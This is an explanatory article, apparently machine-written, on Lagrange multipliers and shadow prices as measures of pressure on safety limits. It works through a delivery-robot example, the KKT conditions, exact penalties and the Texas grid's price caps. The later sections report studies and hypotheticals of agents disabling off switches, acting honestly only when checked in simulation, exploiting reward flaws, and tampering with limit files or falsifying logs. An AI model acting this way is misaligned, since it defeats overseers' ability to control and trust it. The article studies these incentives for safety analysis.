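# Shadow prices and Lagrange multipliers as measures of pressure on a safety limit

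## Constrained optimisation, binding limits and multipliers

Constrained optimisation is the mathematics of finding the best choice that a set of rules permits. A factory looks for the most profitable output it can make with its machines, and an engineer looks for the lightest bridge that will carry a given load. The objective is the quantity that the optimiser maximises, whether or not it is what people really want, and limits restrict how far the optimiser may raise it. Each limit has a Lagrange multiplier, a number that is zero when the limit makes no difference to the choice. Otherwise, in well-behaved problems, the multiplier is the rate at which the best result would improve if the limit were loosened slightly.

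A limit that stops an optimiser changes what the optimiser does, but not what its objective favours. This matters most for limits that people impose for safety, such as a cap on a firm's emissions or a ceiling on some measure of harm that an AI system must respect while it earns reward. Two systems can behave identically, both exactly at their limits, but have different multipliers because one system's objective strongly favours going further and the other's does not.

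### A delivery robot with a speed limit

Suppose a delivery robot's software picks the speed x that maximises earnings per trip, which are 10x − x² dollars. The first term is the value of faster trips, and the second is the cost of battery use and wear, which grows with the square of the speed. The slope, 10 − 2x, is the rate at which earnings rise with speed. It shrinks as the robot goes faster and reaches zero at x = 5, so without a speed limit the robot picks 5 and earns 25 dollars. At a speed of 6 it would earn 24 dollars.

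Now the owner of the site forbids speeds above d, and sets d = 3. The robot picks 3 and earns 21 dollars. At that speed the slope is 10 − 6 = 4, so going slightly faster would earn about 4 dollars more per unit of speed. The rule removes speeds above 3 from the robot's options, but the formula for earnings does not contain d, so software that ranks speeds by earnings still ranks 4 above 3, and 5 above 4.

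The limit d is the largest amount of a measured cost that the optimiser may incur; here the measured cost is the robot's speed, x. Slack is the unused part of the limit, d − x. A limit is active when the slack is zero, and it is binding when it is active and also has a positive multiplier. Many authors treat "active" and "binding" as synonyms. Kjeldsen (2000), in *A Contextualized Historical Analysis of the Kuhn–Tucker Theorem in Nonlinear Programming*, for example, uses "the binding—or active—constraints" to mean those that hold with equality. The distinction is useful in cases such as d = 5, where the limit is active but not binding because the robot runs exactly at its limit and would not go any faster if the owner abolished the rule.

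### The Lagrangian

Ordinary calculus finds the top of a smooth hill by looking for the place where the slope is zero. At the robot's constrained optimum the slope is 4, so the method fails unless the rule somehow becomes part of the function. Bariya (2026), in *Duality in Optimization*, a visual tutorial on the subject, starts from the most literal way to do this: add an infinite penalty for every forbidden choice and no penalty for any permitted one. The result represents the rule perfectly, but it has a cliff at the limit, where calculus is of no use. The Lagrangian replaces the cliff with a straight line. For the robot it is

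L(x, λ) = 10x − x² − λ(x − d).

The multiplier λ works like a fee that charges the robot λ dollars for each unit of speed above d and credits it the same amount for each unit below. Sign conventions vary (Bariya's multipliers are zero or negative), but the logic is the same.

The fee has to be set at the right level. With d = 3 and a fee of 1 dollar, the speed that maximises L is 4.5, which breaks the rule. With a fee of 6 dollars, the best speed is 2, which is needlessly slow. With a fee of 4 dollars, L becomes 6x − x² + 12, which peaks at x = 3 with a value of 21. A robot free to travel at any speed, but charged 4 dollars per unit above 3, would therefore choose 3 and earn the same as it does under the rule.

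The same fee comes out of a two-player game, which Bariya uses to build intuition. In the robot's version, one player picks x to make L large and the other picks a non-negative λ to make L small. If the first player breaks the limit, the second can keep raising the fee, which lowers L without bound. If the first player leaves slack, the second sets the fee to zero, since a positive fee would raise L. At a saddle point of L, neither player can do better by moving alone. The Princeton mathematicians Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker built their general theory on this kind of point. For d = 3, the saddle point is x = 3, λ = 4.

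For any fee, the highest value of L is at least as large as anything the robot can earn within the limit, because a robot that obeys the rule never pays the fee and may collect a refund. Each fee therefore gives an upper bound on what the robot can earn within the limit. The bound is 23.25 dollars for a fee of 1, 21 dollars for a fee of 4 and 22 dollars for a fee of 6. The lowest bound, 21 dollars, is the true optimum. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) works through a minimisation example, x² when x must be at least 1, in which each price gives a lower bound instead. The best price there is 2, and its bound equals the true minimum of 1. Finding the best fee is called the dual problem, which is why λ is also called the dual variable.

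### The four conditions

Trying out fees one at a time is unnecessary. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions pick out the right speed and the right fee together. For the robot there are four:

1. Stationarity: 10 − 2x − λ = 0. At the chosen speed, the slope of earnings equals the fee.
2. Feasibility: x ≤ d. The robot obeys the rule.
3. Non-negative multiplier: λ ≥ 0. The fee may discourage speed but may not reward it.
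4. Complementary slackness: λ(x − d) = 0. Either the fee is zero or the slack is zero, and possibly both are.

Kuhn and Tucker stated the conditions for any number of variables and limits in *Nonlinear Programming* (1951). They also required the variables to be non-negative, so their version of stationarity allows the slope of L to be negative for a variable at zero. A moving robot has a positive speed, so the plain equation is enough.

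Complementary slackness leaves two cases, λ = 0 and x = d. If λ = 0, stationarity gives x = 5, which satisfies the limit only if d is at least 5. If x = d, stationarity gives λ = 10 − 2d, which is non-negative only if d is at most 5. With d = 3, the first case fails and the second gives λ = 4. With d = 6, the first case gives x = 5 and λ = 0, with one unit of slack. The second case would give x = 6 and λ = −2, in effect rewarding the robot for going faster than the objective favours, but the third condition rules this out. With d = 5, both cases give x = 5 and λ = 0.

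| Limit d | Speed x | Earnings | Slack | Multiplier λ | Status of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | $21 | 0 | 4 | active and binding |
| 4 | 4 | $24 | 0 | 2 | active and binding |
| 5 | 5 | $25 | 0 | 0 | active, not binding |
| 6 | 5 | $25 | 1 | 0 | not active |

Someone who watched only the robot's speed would see it running at the limit in the first three rows. Complementary slackness implies that the multiplier is zero if there is slack, but the reverse does not hold. At d = 5, the multiplier is zero even though there is no slack. Bariya sorts solutions into those on the boundary with a non-zero multiplier and those at the free optimum with a zero multiplier. This is broadly right, but the robot at d = 5 is both on the boundary and at the free optimum. A small change in d removes this overlap. If the owner lowers d to 4.9, the multiplier becomes 0.2 and the limit binds; if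 the owner raises it to 5.1, slack appears.

At d = 3, the multiplier is 4 dollars per unit of speed, and the rule costs the robot a total of 25 − 21 = 4 dollars a trip. These are different quantities that happen to be equal in this example. At d = 4, the multiplier is 2 dollars per unit of speed, while the total cost is 1 dollar a trip.

Kuhn and Tucker proved that a point satisfying the four conditions is a true optimum when the objective and the functions that express the limits are concave (roughly, when they curve downward or run straight). The robot's solution is therefore a true optimum, because its earnings curve downward and its speed limit is a straight line. If the functions are not concave, the conditions can also hold at points that are not the best available.

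The second proviso, which Kuhn and Tucker called the constraint qualification, concerns whether a multiplier exists at all. Cottle (2012), in *William Karush and the KKT Theorem*, gives a simpler requirement that serves the same purpose: at the optimum, the gradients of the active limits must be linearly independent. With a single limit, this means only that the function expressing it must have a non-zero slope there. The robot's limit, x − 3 ≤ 0, meets this requirement. But the owner could have written the rule as (x − 3)³ ≤ 0, which permits exactly the same speeds. The slope of (x − 3)³ at x = 3 is zero, so the stationarity condition would be 10 − 6 − λ · 0 = 0, which no value of λ satisfies. The robot still stops at 3, and its earnings still rise at 4 dollars per unit there, but there is no multiplier to measure this. Kuhn and Tucker's own example is a permitted region in two dimensions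 that narrows to an outward-pointing cusp, with the optimum at the tip. A multiplier therefore depends on how the limit is written as well as on which choices it allows.

### Where the idea came from

Talk of pressure on a limit has a literal origin in mechanics. Joseph-Louis Lagrange set out the method in the chapters on statics in his *Mécanique analytique*, whose first volume appeared in 1788. Bussotti (2003), in *On the Genesis of the Lagrange Multipliers*, shows that Lagrange was looking for general equations of equilibrium for bodies that are not free to move in every direction. For each constraint, he added a term with an undetermined coefficient to the ordinary forces, and he treated these coefficients as forces too. For example, when a book rests on a table, gravity still pulls on it with full strength, the table pushes back, and the multiplier measures that push. Lagrange's constraints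 were equations, however, and the multiplier of an equation can have either sign. A robot ordered to travel at exactly 6 would have λ = −2. Multipliers are restricted to non-negative values when the constraints are inequalities, as with the table, which can push the book up but cannot hold it down.

The idea of treating multipliers as prices came from economic planning. In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich published a booklet on organising production. Tjalling Koopmans (1975), in his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, credits it with showing that the best production plan comes with a valuation for every resource and product. Kantorovich first called these valuations "resolving multipliers". The booklet remained unknown in the West until the late 1950s or early 1960s. By then Koopmans had worked on how to route shipments at least cost, and George Dantzig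 and his colleagues, prompted by the United States Air Force's scheduling problems, had rediscovered the general model and named it linear programming. Dantzig's simplex method can compute the best plan and the valuations together. Kantorovich (1975), in his own Nobel lecture, *Mathematics in Economics*, attributes the name "shadow prices" to Koopmans.

Koopmans restated the conditions for the linear case in words. Every production process in use makes zero profit at the shadow prices, and no process makes a positive profit. Every good that the plan does not use up has a price of zero, and no good has a negative price. The profit conditions correspond to stationarity, and the price conditions correspond to complementary slackness and the sign of the multiplier. The robot at d = 3 likewise makes zero profit on its last bit of speed, which earns 4 dollars per unit and incurs a fee of 4 dollars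 per unit.

Kuhn and Tucker presented the extension from linear to nonlinear problems at a symposium in Berkeley in 1950, and their theorem became famous almost at once. William Karush had already proved it in 1939, the year of Kantorovich's booklet, in an unpublished master's thesis at the University of Chicago. Cottle recounts that Kuhn learned of the thesis from a textbook in 1974 and wrote to Karush to acknowledge that he had been first. Kjeldsen attributes the long neglect to the setting in which Karush worked. The Chicago department specialised in problems with infinitely many variables and regarded a finite version as tidying up, whereas a decade later planners and the military had a use for it.

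### Two questions

Kantorovich hoped that his valuations would guide decisions as well as describe a plan. He argued that if factories and ministries made their decisions at those prices, what was profitable for each of them would be profitable for the whole economy. But in the same lecture he conceded that the work of local bodies was in practice judged by actual prices and established methods of assessment, which were hard to replace.

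The robot's multiplier also does not establish what the robot will do. The robot's software chooses a speed, and nothing in the example lets it choose d. It is therefore unclear whether the multiplier of 4 at d = 3 means that the robot has a 4-dollar reason to get the limit raised, or whether an incentive to loosen the limit requires something more than a positive multiplier. A second, practical question is whether a multiplier can still measure how hard a trained AI system presses against a safety limit. The robot's multiplier is easy to find because its earnings follow a known formula, but usually no one can write down the objective of a trained AI system.

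## Three exact meanings of pressure on a limit

Both questions depend on what "pressure" means. For the robot at its limit of 3, it could mean the extra money a slightly looser limit would bring in, the force with which the limit holds the robot back, or the fine that would keep the robot at 3 if the owner abolished the limit. These are measured differently, but in the robot's case all three equal 4 dollars per unit of speed. The proofs that they agree also show when they can differ.

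### What a slightly looser limit is worth

Let V(d) be the most the robot can earn under limit d. For limits up to 5, the robot drives at speed d, so V(d) = 10d − d². Above 5, V(d) stays at 25. Raising the limit from 3 to 3.1 raises V from 21 to 21.39 dollars, a gain of 3.9 dollars per unit of speed. Raising it from 3 to 3.01 gains 3.99 dollars per unit. The rate approaches 4 as the increase shrinks. This value, the derivative dV/dd at d = 3, is the shadow price of the limit.

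The match with the multiplier holds beyond the robot example. Lee (2026) derives it for minimisation problems in the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*. For maximisation, let f(x) be the objective, c(x) the measured cost and x*(d) the best choice under limit d, and suppose the limit stays active when d changes slightly.

1. By definition, V(d) = f(x*(d)), so the chain rule gives dV/dd = f′(x*) · dx*/dd. The best value changes only because the best choice moves.
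2. Stationarity gives f′(x*) = λc′(x*).
3. The best choice stays on the limit, so c(x*(d)) = d. Differentiating both sides gives c′(x*) · dx*/dd = 1.
4. Putting step 2 into step 1, and then using step 3, gives dV/dd = λ · c′(x*) · dx*/dd = λ.

The answer does not depend on dx*/dd, the rate at which the best choice moves as the limit changes, so we can find what a slightly looser limit is worth without solving the problem again. Economists call this general principle the envelope theorem. If the limit has slack, loosening it slightly changes nothing, which agrees with a multiplier of zero. If there are several limits, the same steps apply to each in turn, with the others held fixed.

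The shadow price assumes that the optimiser readjusts when the limit changes. A robot that kept driving at 3 would gain nothing from a limit of 3.1. The derivation also assumes that the multiplier is unique. Suppose the owner posts the same rule twice, as x ≤ 3 and as 2x ≤ 6. Stationarity then requires only that λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 4, which infinitely many pairs satisfy. Loosening only one of the limits gains nothing, because the other still applies. Lee gives a similar example to show that redundant limits make individual shadow prices ambiguous.

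### A cap on the gain from any loosening

The envelope argument covers small changes, but an owner may be considering a large one. If the problem is concave, so that the objective never curves upward and the measured cost never curves downward, the multiplier also caps the gain from a loosening u of any size:

V(d + u) ≤ V(d) + λu.

The proof goes back to the Lagrangian, L = f(x) − λ(c(x) − d). In a concave problem L is itself concave in x, and stationarity makes its slope zero at the constrained optimum, so that point is the highest on L. The fee term is zero there by complementary slackness, and L therefore equals V(d). For every x, permitted or not, it follows that

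f(x) ≤ V(d) + λ(c(x) − d).

Any x that the looser limit permits has c(x) − d ≤ u. Since λ is not negative, such an x has an objective value of at most V(d) + λu. This holds for the best such x, which proves the inequality.

For the robot, raising the limit from 3 to 5 gives 25 ≤ 21 + 8. The actual gain is 4 dollars rather than 8 because the slope of earnings falls from 4 to zero as the limit rises. Abolishing the limit has the same effect as raising it to 5, so the gain from abolishing it is also at most 8 dollars. The inequality also holds when u is negative. For example, lowering the limit from 3 to 2 cuts earnings to 16 dollars, which is below 21 − 4 = 17. The shadow price thus overstates the gain from loosening the limit by a large amount and understates the loss from tightening it by a large amount.

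A small multiplier on a safety limit is reassuring. At d = 4.9, the robot's multiplier is 0.2, so removing the limit could add at most 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 dollars a trip. A large multiplier does not guarantee a large gain, because the slope could fall to zero just past the limit. If the problem is not concave, the upper bound on the gain can fail, and removing a limit with a tiny multiplier can bring a large gain.

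Randomising can produce concavity, so concavity is less rare than it may sound. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) studies a supervising program that picks one of several ready-made controllers for a machine before each run. The program tries to minimise a loss while keeping the average of some cost within a budget. If it chooses at random, the expected loss and expected cost are weighted averages over the controllers, so the problem is linear in the probabilities, however irregular the machine's behaviour is. The same inequality therefore holds. No way of choosing controllers can bring the expected loss below that of the best permitted way by more than λ times the amount by which its expected cost exceeds the budget.

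In one test, Pandit and colleagues limited how far a simulated drone with six controllers could rise, on average, above its target height. When they tightened the limit from 2 centimetres to 0.5, the lowest attainable loss rose from 0.116 to 0.292 and the multiplier rose from 0.11 to 6.04. In a concave problem, the multiplier can only rise or stay level as the limit tightens. By the inequality, the graph of V never rises above the line that touches it at d with slope λ. This holds at every d, so the graph is steepest where the limit is tightest.

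### The push of the limit

*The Lagrangian Brain* (He and Wu, 2026) proposes a theory of how brains respect rules and goals, using a bead on a wire as its model. The wire affects the bead only through a force, which appears when the bead presses on the wire and is exactly as strong as needed to keep the bead there. The multiplier measures this force, as it does for the book on the table.

In mechanics, a shadow price and a force have the same units. Suppose the book has a mass of one kilogram, so that the table pushes up on it with about 9.8 newtons. Lowering the table by a centimetre would reduce the book's potential energy by about 0.098 joules, which is 9.8 joules per metre. A newton is a joule per metre, so when the objective is to minimise potential energy, the shadow price of the table's height is the force with which the table holds up the book.

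With more than one variable, stationarity becomes a balance of gradients:

∇f(x*) = λ∇c(x*).

The gradient ∇f points in the direction of the objective's fastest rise, and its length is the rate of that rise. The gradient ∇c does the same for the measured cost. One of Lee's exercises, in two variables, can be pictured as a spring pulling a point towards (2, 1) while a wall keeps the point in the region x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. The point comes to rest against the wall at (1.5, 0.5), where the spring's pull is (0.5, 0.5) and the gradient of the cost is (1, 1), so λ is ½.

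At an optimum on the boundary of the permitted region, the objective's gradient must be perpendicular to the boundary and point out of the region. If any part of the gradient ran along the boundary, moving that way would improve the objective without raising the constrained quantity. The multiplier cannot be negative, because the gradient would then point back into the permitted region, and moving inward would improve the objective.

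The strength of the spring's pull is λ times the length of ∇c, or ½ × √2 ≈ 0.71. The multiplier equals the force only if the measured cost rises by one unit per unit of distance, as it does for the robot, where both are 4. If the owner instead writes the limit as 2x ≤ 6, the multiplier is 2 and the slope of the cost is 2, so the force is still 4. Changing a limit's units can therefore double or halve its multiplier without changing the force on the robot. The multipliers of two limits can be compared only if their units match.

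### The fine that would keep the robot at 3

He and Wu describe a penalty as a fixed price and a multiplier as a price that keeps rising until the optimiser obeys the rule. A natural question is how high a fixed price has to be to have the same effect. Suppose the owner abolishes the speed limit and instead fines the robot p dollars for each unit of speed above 3. The Lagrangian's fee also credits the robot for driving below 3, but the fine does not. The robot now maximises

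10x − x² − p · max(0, x − 3).

At speeds above 3, the slope is 10 − 2x − p, which is zero at x = 5 − p/2. If that speed is below 3, the robot runs at 3, because going any slower would reduce its earnings without reducing the fine.

| Rate p | Speed under the fine | Earnings before the fine | Fine paid | Net earnings | Speed under the fee with credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | $25.00 | $0.00 | $25.00 | 5 |
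| 1 | 4.5 | $24.75 | $1.50 | $23.25 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4 | $24.00 | $2.00 | $22.00 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.5 | $22.75 | $1.50 | $21.25 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3 | $21.00 | $0.00 | $21.00 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | $21.00 | $0.00 | $21.00 | 2 |

At a rate of 2, the robot drives at 4, pays a fine of 2 dollars and keeps 22, more than the 21 it would earn by staying at 3. At any rate of 4 or more it stays at 3, whereas the fee with credit works only at exactly 4. Someone setting a fine therefore needs to know only an upper bound on the multiplier. An optimiser that is reluctant to break a rule behaves as though it faced an internal fine of this kind. The size of that fine is the optimiser's resistance, which is a separate quantity from the shadow price.

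A penalty is exact if some finite rate reproduces the constrained optimum. *Exact Penalty Functions in Nonlinear Programming* (Han and Mangasarian, 1979) proves a general theorem about when this happens. Suppose the problem is concave, any equality constraints are linear, and some choice satisfies them while leaving slack in every limit. Then the constrained optimum is also an optimum under any penalty rate at least as large as the multiplier. If there are several limits, a single rate applied to the sum of the excesses has to be at least the largest multiplier, while a rate applied only to the largest excess has to be at least the sum of the multipliers.

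For a single limit, the theorem follows from the inequality for large loosenings. A choice that exceeds the limit by e earns at most V(d) + λe before the fine, and so at most V(d) − (p − λ)e after it. If p is at least λ, this is never more than V(d). If p is below λ, a small enough step over the limit gains almost λ per unit and is fined only p per unit, which leaves a net gain. The multiplier λ is therefore the lowest fine per unit that removes any net gain from exceeding the limit.

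Han and Mangasarian also proved a local version that does not need concavity. If a curvature condition holds at the optimum, a fine above the multiplier makes the optimum better than every nearby choice, though a more distant choice might still be better even with the fine.

The fine has to start abruptly at the limit to keep the robot from exceeding it. Suppose the owner charges p(x − 3)² dollars instead, which is almost nothing for a very small excess. The robot then drives at 3 + 2/(1 + p), which is 3.4 for p = 4 and 3.02 for p = 99, and no finite p brings it down to 3. At the speed the robot picks, this fine grows at a rate of 4p/(1 + p), which is 3.2 for p = 4 and 3.96 for p = 99. As p increases, that rate tends to the multiplier, 4. *Enhanced Optimality Conditions and Exact Penalty Functions* (Bertsekas and Koksal, 2000) uses a sequence of squared penalties like this one to derive conditions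 that an optimum must satisfy.

The other detail is how the owner writes the limit. The rule (x − 3)³ ≤ 0, which has no multiplier, has no exact fine either. At 100 dollars per unit of (x − 3)³, the robot still drives at about 3.11. This is no accident, since Han and Mangasarian showed that wherever an exact penalty exists, multipliers exist too. Bertsekas and Koksal collected conditions that guarantee an exact penalty, at least against nearby choices. For problems without equations, any one of the following is enough:

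- The gradients of the active limits are linearly independent.
- Some direction of movement lowers the measured cost of every active limit at once.
- Every limit is linear.

Under the same conditions, Bertsekas and Koksal proved that there is always a set of multipliers that is what they call informative. This means that, arbitrarily close to the optimum, there are points that break every limit whose multiplier is positive and achieve a better value of the objective.

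A second test in the drone study shows what happens when the weight on violations is too low. Each day, the supervisor picked one of eight thermostat schedules for a simulated building to save energy while keeping discomfort within 10 kelvin-hours (a kelvin-hour is one hour spent one degree outside the comfortable range). The multiplier of this budget was 0.31. Pandit and colleagues' program raises the weight on discomfort only as far as needed, up to a maximum. With the maximum at 0.1, below the multiplier, discomfort stayed near 29 kelvin-hours a day for the whole run, almost three times the budget. With the maximum at 5 or 10, it settled very close to the budget within about 2,500 simulated days. A maximum of 100 also kept discomfort close to the budget but used slightly more energy, because the program experiments more at this setting.

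### A ceiling from a safe fallback

Setting a high enough fine requires some idea of how large the multiplier could be. A safe fallback provides one. Let x₀ be a choice that stays inside the limit with slack s = d − c(x₀). In a concave problem, the bound f(x) ≤ V(d) + λ(c(x) − d) holds for every choice, including this one, so f(x₀) ≤ V(d) − λs. Rearranging gives

λ ≤ (V(d) − f(x₀)) / s.

The multiplier cannot exceed the value lost by falling back, divided by the fallback's slack. A robot that stands still earns nothing and has a slack of 3, so the multiplier is at most 21/3 = 7. Driving at 2 earns 16 dollars with a slack of 1, which lowers the ceiling to (21 − 16)/1 = 5. If the multiplier were above either ceiling, a robot that paid the fee with credit would earn more by falling back and collecting the credit, so 3 would not be its best speed. An estimate of V(d) that is too high still gives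 a valid ceiling. For example, using the unrestricted earnings of 25 dollars instead of 21 gives a ceiling of 25/3, or about 8.3, for standing still.

Pandit and colleagues scale their losses to lie between 0 and 1, so a fallback can lose at most 1 and the ceiling is 1/s. In the building test, the slack was 0.111 on their scale, which gives a ceiling of 9, and the multiplier was 0.31. In the main drone test, with a budget of 1.75 centimetres, the ceiling was 15 and the multiplier was 1.16. The ceiling is valid but well above the multiplier, and the gap widens as the fallback's slack shrinks. A drone budget of 0.5 centimetres leaves very little slack, because even the most cautious choice of controllers overshoots by about 0.44 centimetres on average. With that budget, the ceiling was about 350 and the multiplier was 6.04.

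This method requires a concave problem and a fallback with known slack. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) uses a cruder bound that requires neither. Its method trains language models with a learned reward for helpfulness and a learned score for harmfulness, and penalizes average harmfulness above a threshold at a fixed rate. Suppose the reward lies between 0 and R. Exceeding the threshold can then raise the reward by at most R, so the total penalty at the optimum is at most R. A penalty rate of R/ε therefore keeps the excess within ε.

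The disadvantage is that the rate grows without bound as the tolerance shrinks. For the robot, whose earnings never exceed 25 dollars, this method would require a rate of 250 to hold the excess to 0.1, even though a rate of 4 removes the excess entirely. In their training runs, the researchers used a moderate fixed rate instead of computing one from the bound, and tested how much the choice mattered.

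### Price caps on the Texas power grid

Electricity grids use prices and fines of this kind. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, describes its use of them in *Methodology for Setting Maximum Shadow Prices for Network and Power Balance Constraints* (2024). ERCOT's dispatch program calculates the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading any transmission line. The shadow price of a line's limit is how much the total cost would rise if the limit fell by one megawatt. These prices affect what generators receive at each location, so a generator earns less if its output would add to the overload and more if its output would relieve it.

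ERCOT caps the shadow prices at levels that the state's Public Utility Commission approves. In the October 2024 version, the cap is 5,251 dollars per megawatt for limits that apply in normal operation. For limits that guard against the failure of a single component, the cap depends on the line's voltage: 4,500 dollars above 200 kilovolts, 3,500 dollars from 100 to 200 kilovolts, and 2,800 dollars below 100 kilovolts. When a price reaches its cap, it stops rising and the program lets the flow exceed the limit. The cap is therefore a fine per megawatt of excess, and a line whose multiplier would be higher than the cap is like the robot that pays 2 dollars per unit and drives at 4.

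The caps are less permissive than they look, because relieving a line can require moving a great deal of power. Suppose two generators differ by only 2 percentage points in the share of their output that flows over the line. Taking one megawatt off the line then means shifting 50 megawatts of output from one to the other. Under the cap of 5,251 dollars, the program makes this swap only if the second generator's price is at most 105.02 dollars per megawatt-hour above the first's. Allowing the swap at a difference of 5,000 dollars would require a cap of 250,000 dollars. ERCOT calculates that if the line stayed overloaded even then, that cap could add 125,000 dollars per megawatt-hour to the price at some locations. With the cap of 5,251 dollars, the same increase is limited to 2,625.50 dollars.

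Once a price reaches its cap, the line's safety depends on other measures. Operators can reroute power by switching lines, start more generators, override the program's limits on individual plants or prepare to cut off some customers. If the program repeatedly fails to bring a line within its limit, such as for more than 20 hours in 30 days, ERCOT recalculates the cap for that line and may lower it, though at first not below $2,000.

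A line's shadow price measures the pressure on its limit as long as the price is below the cap. At the cap, the price shows only that the pressure is at least that high, so two lines with the same 5,251-dollar price may be under very different amounts of pressure.

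## Whether a positive price gives a system a motive to loosen its limit

A transmission line in Texas can have a shadow price of thousands of dollars per megawatt, yet the dispatch program takes the line's limit as given and does nothing to get it raised. Many people nevertheless expect that an AI system held back by a limit will try to loosen it. That expectation rests on four premises:

1. The system maximises some quantity R under a limit.
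2. The limit binds, so its multiplier λ is positive.
3. The system judges changes to the limit by R alone.
4. The system has actions that could change the limit, or change what the limit covers.

If all four hold, the system will spend up to about λ per unit to loosen the limit.

Suppose the delivery robot can buy a higher speed limit for k dollars per unit on each trip. Raising the limit by u units increases its earnings by at most 4u dollars, so it buys nothing if k is 4 or more. At 1 dollar per unit, it buys 1.5 units and drives at 4.5. It would drive at the same speed under a fine of 1 dollar per unit, because this kind of optimiser treats a fine the same way as a payment for permission.

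The multiplier only approximates the value of a large change. Raising the limit from 3 to 4 is worth 3 dollars a trip to the robot, although the multiplier is 4. The multiplier is also a value per trip, but a change to the limit may last for many trips. If a single payment raised the limit to 4 for the next 1,000 trips, a robot that counted all of those trips equally would pay up to 3,000 dollars, while one whose objective covered only the current trip would pay up to 3. A system with a small multiplier can therefore have a strong motive to loosen its limit if its objective extends far into the future.

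### Learners that ignore their limits

Premise 1 requires the system's choices to take the limit into account, which some trained systems do not do. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to earn reward, in settings where a supervisor or safety filter can override their actions.

Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the future reward of each action by assuming that the agent will always take the best available action afterwards, without accounting for the possibility that a supervisor will override that later action. Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning, given enough exploration, settles on the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever intervened. In one of their tests, a supervisor could stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled its off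 switch. Q-learning agents left the switch alone, but evolution strategies, which try variations on a whole policy and keep those that earn more reward, produced agents that disabled it.

Another test offered a choice between a simulated task and a real one, both with a flaw in the reward that the agent could exploit. Completing the task honestly earned 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earned 1 and 3. Whenever the agent entered the real task, the supervisor checked what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task, for a reward of −3. The methods gave three different results, each of them the same in all 100 training runs:

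- Q-learning agents chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor stopped them.
- A version of the Sarsa algorithm that learns from the actions actually carried out chose the simulated task, where it could exploit the flaw without a check.
- Evolution strategies found a policy that behaves honestly in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality.

The rewards and the supervisor were the same throughout, so the size of the possible gain cannot explain the difference. The Q-learning agent keeps running into its limit but never learns to avoid it. The same failure extends to interference that an agent ought to avoid. In a third test, Q-learning agents drank a bottle of whisky that made many of their later moves random, and agents trained by evolution strategies did not drink it.

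### Three robots that drive at 3

Even among systems that respond to their limits, different objectives can produce the same behaviour. For example, three delivery robots with different objectives might all drive at 3 when the limit is 3.

The rule-reading robot is the one in the earlier examples, whose software reads the limit from a file and picks the most profitable speed within it. If the owner changes the limit to 4, the robot drives at 4 and earns 24 dollars instead of 21.

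The developer trained the priced robot on its earnings minus 4 dollars per unit of speed. Suppose the robot acquired exactly this objective, 10x − x² − 4x, which peaks at x = 3. If the owner raises the limit to 4, the robot stays at 3, because driving at 4 would lower its objective from 9 to 8. Since the objective already includes the price, a limit of 3 is active but not binding for this robot, and premise 2 fails.

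The deferential robot prefers higher earnings too, but it also values keeping the limit the owner chose. Its software ranks every outcome in which the robot caused a change to the limit below every outcome in which it did not. If the owner raises the limit to 4, the robot drives at 4 and earns 3 dollars more, but it would pay nothing to make the owner raise it, so premise 3 fails.

| Robot | Speed at a limit of 3 | Speed if the owner raises the limit to 4 | Most it would pay per trip for a limit of 4 |
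|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-reading | 3 | 4 | $3 |
| Priced | 3 | 3 | $0 |
| Deferential | 3 | 4 | $0 |

An observer can identify the priced robot by raising the limit. To tell the other two apart, the observer has to give them a chance to influence the limit.

All three robots give up earnings at a rate of 4 dollars per unit of speed. Someone bears this opportunity cost in every case, but it gives the robot a motive to loosen the limit only if premises 3 and 4 also hold. With the rule-reading robot, the pressure is on the deployed system itself, which would raise its limit whenever it could do so cheaply enough. With the priced robot, the pressure is on the developer, who could retrain the robot with a price of 2 dollars per unit so that it drives at 4. With the deferential robot, the pressure is on the owner, who loses 3 dollars a trip by choosing a limit of 3 instead of 4 and may consider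 the added safety worth the money.

Pressure can also come from the training process. Evolution strategies favour a policy that disables the off switch because it earns more, whether or not the policy represents the switch as an obstacle. If training counts only R and the system can affect its limit during training, premises 3 and 4 hold for the training process even if they are false of the system at the start. Further training on earnings alone could turn a deferential robot into one that tampers with its file.

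The priced robot also has a weakness, because its price is fixed. If demand rises and earnings become 12x − x², its objective becomes 8x − x², which peaks at 4. A limit of 3 would now bind this robot, with a multiplier of 2. If the owner has abolished the limit as unnecessary, the robot speeds up to 4.

The motive also depends on how the objective refers to the limit. A common suggestion is to subtract an enormous amount from the objective for any violation. Suppose the robot loses a million dollars if it drives faster than the number in the file. It will not speed, but it still gains 3 dollars a trip if the number becomes 4, so it has the same motive as the rule-reading robot to change the file. If it instead loses a million dollars for driving faster than 3, whatever the file contains, the motive disappears. But then the owner cannot raise or lower the limit by editing the file. The deferential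 robot avoids both problems because its limit is whatever number the owner has chosen without interference from the robot.

### Whether the system can reach the limit

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) separates the usefulness of changing something from the ability to change it. The paper represents a decision problem as a diagram whose arrows show what causes what, from the agent's decision, through other variables, to its utility (the quantity it maximises). A variable has value of control if the agent could obtain more utility by setting that variable itself. The robot's speed limit has value of control because the robot earns 21 dollars under a limit of 3 and could earn 25 if it chose the limit. The shadow price measures the same kind of gain, per unit, for a small loosening of the limit.

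An instrumental control incentive also requires that the agent's decision can affect its utility through the variable, so the diagram must contain a path from the decision to the variable and on to the utility. In the original robot example, the speed limit affects earnings, but the robot's choice of speed does not affect the limit. The limit therefore has value of control but no instrumental control incentive. Now suppose that the owner reviews the limit every month based on the robot's safety record. The robot's behaviour this month then affects next month's limit, which affects its later earnings, so the diagram contains the required path. A robot that maximises long-run earnings may then drive carefully to build a good record, or it may falsify its log.

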